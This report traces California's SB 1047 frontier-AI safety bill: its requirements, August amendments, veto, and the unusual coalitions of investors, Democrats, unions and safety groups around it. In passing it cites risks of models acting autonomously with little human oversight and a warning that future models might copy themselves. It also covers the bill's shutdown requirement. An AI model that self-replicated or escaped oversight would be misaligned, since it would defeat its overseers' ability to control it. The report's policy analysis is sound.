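# How SB 1047 Crossed Party and Ideological Lines in AI Politics

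## The bill and the party lines before it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Catastrophic harm meant mass casualties or comparable damage, for instance from weapons built with a model's help or from attacks on infrastructure. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill. Both houses of the legislature, where Democrats held large majorities, passed it in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it a month later.

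The bill became national news partly because of who supported and opposed it. Elon Musk, labor unions and Hollywood actors supported it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed it, as did venture investors who were backing Donald Trump for president. How unusual this division was depends on what the bill would have done and how Californians had divided over earlier technology laws.

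### What the bill required

The bill would not have applied to most companies that build or use AI. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". A new model was covered only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power for that training cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's covered model became a covered developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could change the numbers of operations but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

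These were high thresholds for 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a June hearing, estimated that the most advanced models of the day used about a tenth of the required computing power. The European Union had set a comparable threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a crime if a person did it; or other harms of comparable gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

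Before training a model, a developer had to put protections in place against theft and misuse, be able to shut the model down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out the developer's safeguards, testing procedure and conditions for ordering a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state attorney general on request. The shutdown requirement applied only to models the developer controlled, so a developer that had released a model for anyone to download did not need a way to switch off other people's copies.

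Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for much beyond training and evaluation. The developer made this judgment itself, without an official's prior approval, and the state could contest it in court.

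The developer's obligations would continue after release. Each year, starting in 2026, an independent auditor would examine the developer's compliance, and a senior executive would sign a statement about it. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have to identify any customer who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

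The large developers had already promised to do much of this. CalMatters (2024) reported that in the previous year the major AI companies had reached voluntary agreements with the White House and governments abroad to test their models for dangerous capabilities. SB 1047 would have let a court enforce similar commitments.

The attorney general would have been the main enforcer and could sue for damages and for orders to stop a violation. Civil penalties ran up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the threshold. But the attorney general could seek those penalties only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider,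 among other things, how its protocol compared with those of companies that had built similarly powerful models, so a developer well behind its competitors on safety would have been easier to sue.

The whistleblower provisions applied more broadly than the rest of the bill. They barred covered developers from preventing employees from taking concerns to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner, and from retaliating against those who did. Contractors and unpaid advisers had the same protection. It applied even if the model was below the size threshold or the employer had broken no law, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

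Besides imposing duties, the bill proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who could not afford to rent such capacity. It was to be housed within the University of California if possible. The final text would have created only a 14-member group to design the cluster and report by January 2026, and only if the legislature set money aside.

### From introduction to veto

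Two legislative trackers, LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* and LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, record most of the steps below. In a concurrence vote, the first chamber accepts the second chamber's changes and sends the bill to the governor.

| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill in the Senate |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it |
| 18 June | The Assembly's privacy committee hears it |
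| 2 July | The Assembly's judiciary committee approves it |
| 15 August | The Assembly's appropriations committee approves it with major amendments |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it |
| 29 August | The Senate passes it again, in a concurrence vote |
| 9 September | The bill goes to the governor |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

The August amendments matter most to this report because several groups chose or changed sides around them. Waters (2024) listed five in *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments*. The first removed criminal penalties, so an executive could no longer be prosecuted for perjury over a false statement to the authorities. The second dropped the Frontier Model Division, a planned regulator that in the June version would have reviewed developers' certifications, accredited auditors and charged fees. Its work passed to the attorney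 general and the Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board to approve the agency's regulations.

The June version of the bill required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The third amendment required the developer to take "reasonable care" instead. Because assurance concerns the result, a company might worry that any disaster would prove its assurance worthless. The new standard concerned the company's conduct, so a company that behaved sensibly would have a defense even if something went wrong. This was fairly close to the law that already applied to AI developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill cited the section of the Civil Code that makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The bill's remaining additions to existing law were the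 published protocol, the audit, and the attorney general's power to act before anyone was hurt.

The fourth amendment narrowed that last power by limiting civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. The fifth set the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, which protected small companies that adapt other people's models. The final text was stricter than the June version on the timing of audits, which it made compulsory from 2026 instead of 2028, but it no longer required developers to get an auditor's certificate before releasing a model.

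Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who opposed the bill both before and after the amendments, called the changes "more about optics than substance" in the Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that advocates instead saw the amended bill as a watered-down compromise. The text gives more support to Wald on the core of the bill, since the protocol, the testing and the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model all survived. The advocates have a stronger case on enforcement, because the state lost a dedicated regulator and some of its power to punish carelessness before it did damage.

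### The sides an observer would have expected

Someone who knew only that a California Democrat wanted to regulate large technology companies would have expected Democrats, unions and consumer groups to support the bill and Republicans, business associations and investors to oppose it.

The 2018 fight over net neutrality rules, which forbid internet providers to block or slow particular websites, had roughly followed party lines. The Republican majority on the Federal Communications Commission voted to repeal the national rules in December 2017, and California's Democrats answered with a state law, also by Wiener. The Trump administration sued the state the day the governor signed it. California adopted its data privacy law the same year, over technology companies' objections. In 2024, CalMatters reported, Wiener called the argument that businesses would leave "tired" and reminded his critics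 that opponents of both laws had predicted an exodus that never came.

The early supporters and opponents of SB 1047 fit the usual party lines well. Wiener's three coauthors were all Democrats. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed supporters including the state council of the Service Employees International Union, one of California's most powerful unions, and the state network of Indivisible, a progressive activist group. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, the National Federation of Independent Business and TechNet, a trade association for technology companies. The California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association also opposed the bill. Their members were presumably not planning to spend $100 million training an AI model, so groups like these probably signed as regular members of a business coalition that opposes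 new liability in general.

Still, the pattern had exceptions before SB 1047, and some of them foreshadowed the bill's politics. The 2018 privacy law passed without a single vote against it, partly because legislators wanted to head off a stricter measure headed for the ballot. That same year the legislature passed a resolution endorsing the Asilomar Principles, guidelines from a 2017 conference of AI researchers and other scholars. The principles recognize that the risks of AI are potentially catastrophic or existential. Kevin Kiley, then a Republican member of the Assembly, wrote the resolution. Because a resolution is nonbinding and easy to support, this is weak evidence of Republican appetite for regulation, but it does show that talk of catastrophic AI risk was not yet associated with either party in 2018.

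Democrats had reasons to hesitate that had little to do with ideology. The industry was a large employer in their state and in several of their districts, and Wiener's own district was home to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, described Wiener to the Los Angeles Times as "cross pressured" between experts who feared the technology and constituents who made their living from it. Newsom was warning against overregulation in May, well before the bill reached him.

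The June lists also had oddities. Several start-ups and a few small venture funds supported the bill, alongside research groups that work on AI safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online and might have seemed a natural ally, offered support only if the bill's author changed the text. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, objected that the bill would entrench the largest AI companies, an argument against corporate power that Democrats were used to hearing from industry's critics.

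### Two questions in one vote

Legislators had to answer two questions with a single vote on SB 1047. The first was how dangerous advanced AI is, and in particular whether models would soon be able to help someone kill large numbers of people, or do so without anyone's help. The second was how far government should constrain business, especially before any harm has occurred. Both parties had established positions on the second question after decades of argument over labor law, pollution and privacy. The first question was new to nearly everyone in politics, and party membership was a poor predictor of how someone would answer it.

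The bill's supporters combined two arguments. When it cleared the legislature, Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted one sponsor on the risk of critical harm and another on the need to hold "Big Tech accountable" in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. A person could accept either argument without the other. Someone who distrusts large technology companies but finds AI disasters far-fetched might support the bill as a useful precedent or oppose it for spending effort on the wrong harms. Someone who fears such disasters might still think a state legislature would handle them badly.

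Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is an example of that last position. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, but his company opposed the bill, which was meant to prevent catastrophic harm. OpenAI may have opposed it because it would have had to comply, but the bill would also have regulated Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the same statement. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and ended with what Kohler called measured support.

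Their disagreement was narrower than whether to regulate at all. OpenAI argued that national security risks, such as biological weapons, were a matter for the federal government, while Anthropic doubted that Congress or the market would deal with them adequately. Kohler saw this as one of the issues that divided the two sides even when they agreed about the danger. Another was whether to regulate the misuse of models rather than their development. Wiener did not dispute that Congress was the better place for such a law. He told reporters that he probably would not have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had acted, but that it had passed no major technology regulation since the 1990s apart from banning TikTok.

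## February to July 2024: a dispute within the technology industry

Few people outside the technology world noticed SB 1047 when Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Trade associations for the large technology companies opposed it at once, mostly in letters to legislative committees. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* noted that start-up founders and their investors became vocal only around the time the bill passed the Senate in May. In June Wiener was still calling the argument a dispute among friends, *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024) reported. By July he was comparing it to the gang war in *West Side Story*. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," he told Fortune's Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*.

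### Wiener and his sponsors

Wiener was an unlikely opponent for the industry. Piper (2024), a journalist who interviewed him that summer, wrote that his record on housing and public safety had made him one of the industry's favorite legislators. He also got the idea for the bill from people around the industry. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who helped draft it, told Rodriguez in an August interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast that Wiener became interested through talking with people in San Francisco who were thinking about AI risks. These risks were a common subject at the city's social gatherings.

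Those conversations had started by March 2023, according to *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, a filmmaker's notes on the bill's history. That September, Wiener published an outline, known as an intent bill, to collect comments and attract sponsors, which in California are outside organizations that help draft a bill and campaign for it.

Calvin's employer, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, became one of the bill's three sponsors. It is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit that organized the 2023 statement on extinction signed by Altman and Amodei. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The second sponsor, Encode Justice, was a youth movement that campaigned for what it called safe and equitable AI. The third, Economic Security California Action, belonged to a progressive nonprofit best known for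 promoting guaranteed income.

In April, the sponsors gave the California Senate Judiciary Committee different reasons for the bill. The Center for AI Safety quoted the extinction statement and a warning from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that developers could no longer assume their next models would be unable to copy themselves or cause a catastrophe. Encode Justice listed the bill's safeguards and stressed that it would require nothing of smaller start-ups. Economic Security wrote about market power and did not mention catastrophe in the long passage that the committee's staff quoted from its letter. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and could offer better terms to businesses they owned or favored.

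### CalCompute in a safety bill

Economic Security's concerns explain why a bill about mass casualties also proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute. Teri Olle, the group's director, contributed to CalCompute, according to the podcast episode *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?*, which compared it to a public library for computing power. The supporters' campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, cited a federal precedent, a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing for AI. Universities had far less computing power than companies. The Senate committee's staff quoted a Washington Post report that Meta planned to acquire 350,000 of the specialized chips used for AI, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68.

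The versions of the bill that legislators considered in April and June would also have required developers of covered models and operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform prices, and barred them from discriminating unlawfully among customers. Economic Security described this as a way to help start-ups that the large companies did not own.

The progressive group got a public computing project, CalCompute, and a rule against favoritism. The bill containing them had a prominent author and the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field. The AI safety advocates got a partner whose case did not depend on anyone believing in AI disasters. They could also answer the accusation that the bill served the largest companies by pointing to provisions written against those companies. The Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill, commended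 CalCompute in the same letter in which it dismissed the bill's safety duties as a response to "imagined threats".

The two aims did not fit together perfectly, because people who fear very large AI models have no obvious reason to help more people build them. The April text addressed both aims by directing CalCompute to study the safe deployment of large models and to foster "equitable innovation". Both partners were also suspicious of the large companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, supported the bill but warned that if CalCompute relied on private donations, those companies would probably provide the money and gain influence over it.

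The computing cluster, the progressive half of the bargain, was less certain to happen than the duties on developers. The state could impose those duties at fairly low cost, but the cluster needed public money, and California had a large budget deficit that year.

### The investors' campaign

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds and trains new start-ups, led the public opposition. Y Combinator was an early backer of Airbnb, Dropbox and DoorDash, and about half of the companies it was supporting in 2024 worked on AI. On June 21 it released a letter against the bill signed by more than 140 founders, and claimed to have gathered the signatures in less than 48 hours. Its head of public policy, Luther Lowe, called the letter the voice of "Little Tech".

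Two days earlier, a16z had published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview with one of its partners. Midha told listeners to call their Assembly members, and the firm set up a website with a form letter to send them. He said that founders and investors felt "blindsided". Wiener disputed this on July 1 in a public letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He wrote that Y Combinator had been among the first organizations he approached in 2023 and that he was still waiting for its detailed suggestions. Both accounts could be true, since an ordinary founder was unlikely to have read a legislative outline the previous September.

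The investors presented themselves as defending small companies against a law that would protect the market leaders, but this was hard to reconcile with the leaders' own behavior. *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, found that no large technology company publicly supported the bill. An Assembly committee listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless the bill was amended, and Meta as having "concerns". Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic either lobbied against it or belonged to trade groups that did, though a member does not always agree with its trade group. Transformer also pointed out that a16z and Y Combinator owned stakes in OpenAI.

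Anthropic was closer to neutral than this suggests. Calvin said the company never formally opposed the bill, even while it asked for amendments. But in June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the legislation came too early and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies.

Several well-known researchers opposed the bill, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; and Andrew Ng, who had founded Google's Brain research team. Hinton and Bengio supported it, so legislators could not settle the question by deferring to experts.

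### The arguments over the text

Open models caused some of the sharpest disagreement. Meta released its Llama models with open weights, so anyone could download, run and alter them. Y Combinator argued that the shutdown requirement could amount to a ban on such releases, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener answered that he had never intended the requirement to cover those copies and had amended the bill to make this "crystal clear". He was right about the text as it stood in July, but in April the Senate committee's staff had read the requirement as the critics did, to mean stopping "all copies and derivative models, on all computers and storage devices".

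The bill posed a more lasting difficulty for Meta. The June version required a developer to take reasonable precautions against critical harm from modified copies of its model as well as from the original. Someone who has downloaded a model can train the safeguards out of it, so before each release of Llama, Meta would have had to consider how others might modify it. The filmmaker, who rejected the claim about shutdowns, accepted that the added liability would have discouraged Meta from releasing its models. In his letter, Wiener offered open-source developers an advisory council and a seat on the board of the planned regulator, but this did little to answer the objection. The sponsors could reply that a company unable to keep its model from assisting a mass killing ought to hesitate before publishing it. That is a good argument if models are close to having such abilities, but otherwise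 the requirement would discourage releases for little gain in safety.

Not all open-source developers rejected the bill's purpose. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told Goldman that making developers more accountable was in line with the company's past positions. He worried that the drafters had considered only large companies, even though public bodies, charities or coalitions of researchers might also train a covered model.

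Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But Wiener pointed out that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest mistake about a model would not be perjury.

Midha made a broader complaint, comparing the bill to holding a carmaker responsible for every accident in a car that its driver had modified. He wanted "zero liability at the model layer". Wiener replied that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law, whereas his bill would let only the attorney general sue. Calvin thought many people in the industry had wrongly concluded from Section 230 that software companies could not be sued at all. That federal law protects websites from lawsuits over what their users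 post.

Wiener's account was also partly inaccurate. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe had followed. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, the June text also allowed action against an imminent threat to public safety. It did not yet contain the limit on civil penalties added in August.

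The dispute over start-ups was mainly about the size threshold. The April version covered a model if its training exceeded a limit on computing operations, or if it could be expected to perform about as well as a model that did. The bill set no minimum cost. Midha objected that computing gets cheaper and training methods get more efficient, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover small companies. The criticism was reasonable, and the filmmaker attributes the $100 million minimum that Wiener added in June to the same concern.

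Midha then argued that nobody knew whether the $100 million included researchers' salaries, the cost of data or earlier training runs. The text before the Assembly committee that week settled at least part of this, since it counted only the cost of computing power. His question about fine-tuning was better, because the June text set no minimum cost for companies that adapted someone else's model. Falling prices could eventually have brought smaller companies under the law, a problem the August amendments addressed.

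Some of the campaign's other claims were wrong. Midha's interviewer said an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have been regulated as a national security threat under the bill, and Midha called this "a great historical example". The bill's threshold was based on the total number of operations used to train a model. A G4 performed at most a few billion operations a second and would have needed hundreds of millions of years to reach it. Y Combinator also wrote that companies outside California would escape the law, but it would have applied to any covered developer that did business in the state.

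Lovely, a journalist who favored the bill, complained in *Lies and deception* that a16z's misleading statements spread because more reputable people repeated them. In its reply to Wiener on August 2, a16z (2024) granted that he had good intentions but maintained that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the country's lead in technology.

Correcting these errors was unlikely to end the dispute, because the opponents objected to regulating models at all. Midha wanted the state to pursue people who misuse AI and to spend more on defenses against them. Ng told Goldman that he would welcome a law against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. Wiener answered that other bills before the legislature already dealt with deepfakes and discrimination. The sponsors also had a reason to start with developers, since a rule on the proper use of chatbots would not deter someone planning a biological attack.

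Midha called the risk of models going rogue or producing weapons of mass destruction "highly unlikely" and described safety concerns as largely science fiction. If he was right, the bill imposed costs on developers for almost no safety benefit. He also feared that other states would copy California. Calvin believed that this fear mattered more to many opponents than the details of the bill. That would explain why, as he observed, their opposition grew louder while Wiener was amending the bill to meet their objections.

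### The effective altruism charge

Opponents also attacked the bill's backers for their ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members consider catastrophe from advanced AI one of the most important problems to work on. The Center for AI Safety received funding from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker most closely associated with the movement. Open Philanthropy's main donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded other groups that supported the bill. When a list of these groups circulated online, Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, responded, "EA just doing EA things."

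The label was damaging in 2024 because a jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, once the movement's most famous donor, of fraud the previous November. The label also implied that a small, wealthy network with unusual beliefs was presenting itself as a public movement.

Before the summer, the bill had little organized support from the wider public. The Senate committee's April analysis listed 38 supporters besides the sponsors. Many were AI safety groups, such as Redwood Research, FAR AI and the training program ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. Most of the rest were start-ups and small investment firms. Only a few were groups that legislators in Sacramento hear from every year, such as a council of ironworkers' unions and the state's Indivisible network.

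Hendrycks did not dispute who funded his center. He said that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content", and that the bill was really about national security, including the protection of critical infrastructure. When critics called his stake in an AI company a conflict of interest, he gave up the stake. His remark about the investors had the same weakness as Tan's about effective altruism, because both explained their opponents' motives without addressing whether those opponents were right.

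The charge also applied to only part of the coalition. Economic Security had come to support the bill through its campaign against concentrated corporate power, and unions and start-ups had no evident reason to share the movement's philosophy. Hinton and Bengio had reached their own conclusions about the risks after decades of building the technology.

### Party in the public argument

People in this dispute insulted each other as "doomers", who expected AI to end badly, or "accelerationists", who wanted to build it as fast as possible. Party labels hardly came up, and both sides claimed to be following President Biden. The bill used the same computing threshold as his October 2023 executive order, and Calvin described the bill as an attempt to pick up where the order had left off. The trade associations cited the same order as a reason for California to wait, because federal agencies were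 already writing guidelines under it.

Each side also claimed bipartisan backing. After the Senate vote, Economic Security California Action (2024) advertised the bill's "broad bipartisan support". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published a coalition letter whose signatories complained that the bill departed from the approach of a bipartisan US Senate working group.

This does not prove that the issue was nonpartisan. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship, so anyone who wanted to pass or stop the bill had to persuade them. Opponents had nothing to gain by calling it a Democratic bill, whatever they thought privately.

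Some of those private loyalties soon became public during the presidential election. On July 13, within an hour of the assassination attempt on Donald Trump in Pennsylvania, Elon Musk wrote on X that he fully endorsed Trump. He gave no reasons in that post, but later that month he wrote that he believed in individual freedom and merit, and that the Republican Party now stood for them, as the Democrats once had.

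Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, announced their support for Trump on their podcast on July 16. They presented it as a decision about what was good for start-ups. They objected to the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency, its approach to AI and its proposal to tax the unrealized gains of very wealthy people. A day earlier, the Republican convention had adopted a platform in which the party promised to repeal Biden's order on AI.

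That promise would have pleased opponents of SB 1047, but it also strengthened the sponsors' case for a state law. Hendrycks had already argued that the bill would make safety testing a legal duty that "some future administration" could not rescind. Musk took no public position on the bill until August, when he supported it while Andreessen and Horowitz's firm was still campaigning against it.

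## August 2024: House Democrats join the venture investors in opposition

On August 7, 2024, five days after a16z published its reply to Wiener, his fellow Democrat Zoe Lofgren sent him similar complaints. Lofgren represented San Jose in Congress and was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over AI. She wrote that she rarely commented on state bills and had not expected this one to move quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that he had not heard her concerns before. He found the remark about speed "somewhat puzzling", since he had published an outline almost a year earlier and the bill had since passed five committees and a floor vote.

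On August 15, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill: Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They conceded that it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on state legislation, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, but said the bill would put the state's economy at risk for very little gain in public safety. In her own statement a day later, Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and, as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported, "more harmful than helpful". Lovely wrote in The American Prospect that this appeared to be the first time in her decades in Congress that she had opposed a fellow Democrat's state bill.

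The eight sent their letter before the Assembly's appropriations committee adopted the August amendments, so they were objecting to a bill that still had criminal penalties and a new regulator. On August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas that the amendments had improved the bill but the legislature should still reject it. This second letter is the best guide to the Democrats' case against the final text, but the other six did not sign it, so it doesn't prove that they all still held the same view.

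### The evidence for catastrophic risk

Lofgren's main objection was that the science of AI safety was too young to support a law. In her first letter she wrote that the bill would make developers follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had not yet issued. The eight House Democrats repeated the point to Newsom. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply on behalf of the sponsor Encode Justice, Gandhi countered that the bill did not require developers to follow the guidance and that NIST had published some in July. Wiener was more careful, granting that NIST had issued only a draft, but he said that waiting for complete standards would mean never passing a law.

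In their August 19 letter, Lofgren and Eshoo argued that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem and that researchers still disagreed about its basic definitions. This is a better objection than the claim about missing guidance, which they did not repeat, because a developer might test extensively and still not know whether its model was dangerous. The amended bill's standard of reasonable care answered part of the objection, since it protected a developer that used the best tests available. Poor tests are also a reason to worry, because a company that relies on them cannot rule out a danger.

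The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Lofgren saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Wiener cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. Wiener also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named biological weapons as a potential threat. Lofgren could reasonably reject these warnings and forecasts as proof. In September, though, OpenAI gave a new model its first "medium" rating for biological risk. According to Context's *Battle rages over US's first binding AI safety bill in California*, the rating meant that the model could meaningfully help experts beyond what they could find on the internet. This did not show that a model could enable an amateur, but it strengthened the evidence of danger while Newsom was deciding on the bill.

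Lofgren and Eshoo preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. Such controls would be a sensible precaution against a biological attack, whether or not AI played a part, but would do nothing about cyberattacks on power grids or banks, which the bill also covered.

Lofgren also complained that the bill ignored existing harms, including misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. Wiener thought she was treating California's legislature, which considers proposals one at a time, like Congress, which often combines many in one large bill. He named nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on subjects from deepfakes in political advertising to automated decisions, and said that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed those too. His list was a good answer to most of her examples, but none of the nine bills addressed environmental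 damage or job losses.

### Open models and academic research

Lofgren repeated the investors' mistake about open models and the shutdown requirement. She wrote that no entrepreneur would build on a model with a "kill switch" that its developer could use at any time. Wiener corrected her, as he had corrected Y Combinator. Lofgren and Eshoo left the argument out of their second letter.

Their concern about liability was harder to answer. The bill protected small companies that spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, but Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* explained in a correction that liability in those cases stayed with the original developer. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so Meta would still have been liable for the cheap modifications that worried it most. It would have owed only reasonable care,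 but a cautious legal department might still have advised against releasing the model.

Lofgren had some support from the Biden administration on this point. In July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, had advised the government to monitor openly released models but not to restrict them for the time being. SB 1047 did not forbid such releases, but Lofgren feared that liability would discourage them.

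Lofgren and Eshoo also warned that the bill could entrench the largest AI companies. They argued that if only a few firms had to comply, those firms would gain influence over the regulators. The amendments had weakened this argument by removing the Frontier Model Division, the agency those firms would have had most reason to try to influence. The largest companies' opposition to the bill also weakened the argument, as it had when the investors made it.

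Pelosi's statement referred readers to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford academic who had written in Fortune that the bill would "harm our budding AI ecosystem". According to CalChamber's *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, Li argued that developers, especially new coders and entrepreneurs, could not predict every possible use of their models. But a new coder was not going to train a $100 million model, and the bill required developers to guard only against catastrophic harms. The bill posed more of an indirect risk to researchers, because companies might stop releasing the open models that universities depend on.

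Lofgren and Eshoo supported the bill's whistleblower protections, its new public reporting requirements and CalCompute, though they noted that CalCompute had no funding. They opposed the core of the bill, which required developers to test for catastrophic capabilities and made them liable for failing to take care.

### Congress, California and the threat to leave

Lofgren and Eshoo reminded Rivas that they had defended California's privacy laws and its authority over air pollution when others in Congress wanted to override them. But they argued that AI was different because the federal government had a substantial interest in it and would have to negotiate with other countries about it. They also worried that the country would lose its lead over China.

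Wiener also preferred a national law and said he would support a strong one even if it overrode California's. He disagreed with Lofgren and Eshoo about what the state should do in the meantime. The two members described a 2020 law on AI research, fifteen committee hearings since 2019 and the work of a House task force, but none of these required a company to test a model before releasing it. They also could not promise such a law, because Republicans controlled the House and decided which bills came to a vote.

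As another argument against state action, the members said that people could release dangerous modified models from other states and Californians could then download them. This was true of someone with no business in California, but much less true of the companies able to spend $100 million on training, because the bill applied to any of them that did business in the state.

The same rule weakened the argument about California's economy. Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from Californians, as Meta had recently withheld an advanced model from Europe. Neither step would have exempted a company that still did business in California, then the world's fifth-largest economy. Dario Amodei, whose company would have had to comply, called the talk of leaving "just theatre", Context reported. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of Silicon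 Valley's economy, who did not expect reasonable regulation with a small compliance burden to drive the industry away. The members had better reason to fear that companies would stay in California and release fewer open models.

After the veto, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, then sent California members of Congress a letter urging them to pass nationally the parts of the bill they had said they liked, including the whistleblower protections (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

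### The mayor, OpenAI and the trade groups

Besides the nine Democrats, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, also opposed the bill. London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener, came out against it on August 27, the day before the Assembly vote. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* quotes a letter in which she asked for more work with industry and the community on a solution without "unnecessary bureaucracy", though amendments had already removed the main new bureaucracy in the bill.

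Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI told Newsom that differing state laws would create a confusing patchwork and that businesses might leave California. Wiener had pointed out to Lofgren that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once recommended something stricter than SB 1047. In 2023 testimony to the US Senate, Altman had proposed that developers of powerful models get a federal license, which was consistent with OpenAI's preference for federal over state regulation. Microsoft also preferred a federal law, but told KQED that it had taken no position on the bill.

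The trade groups repeated many of these arguments. On August 27, eight organizations asked for a veto in a letter that appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). They wrote that they came "from across the ideological spectrum". R Street, NetChoice and TechFreedom favor free markets and light regulation, while the Chamber of Progress describes itself as center-left. The other signers were the Context Fund, the start-up advocacy group Engine, and two regional business associations, the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.

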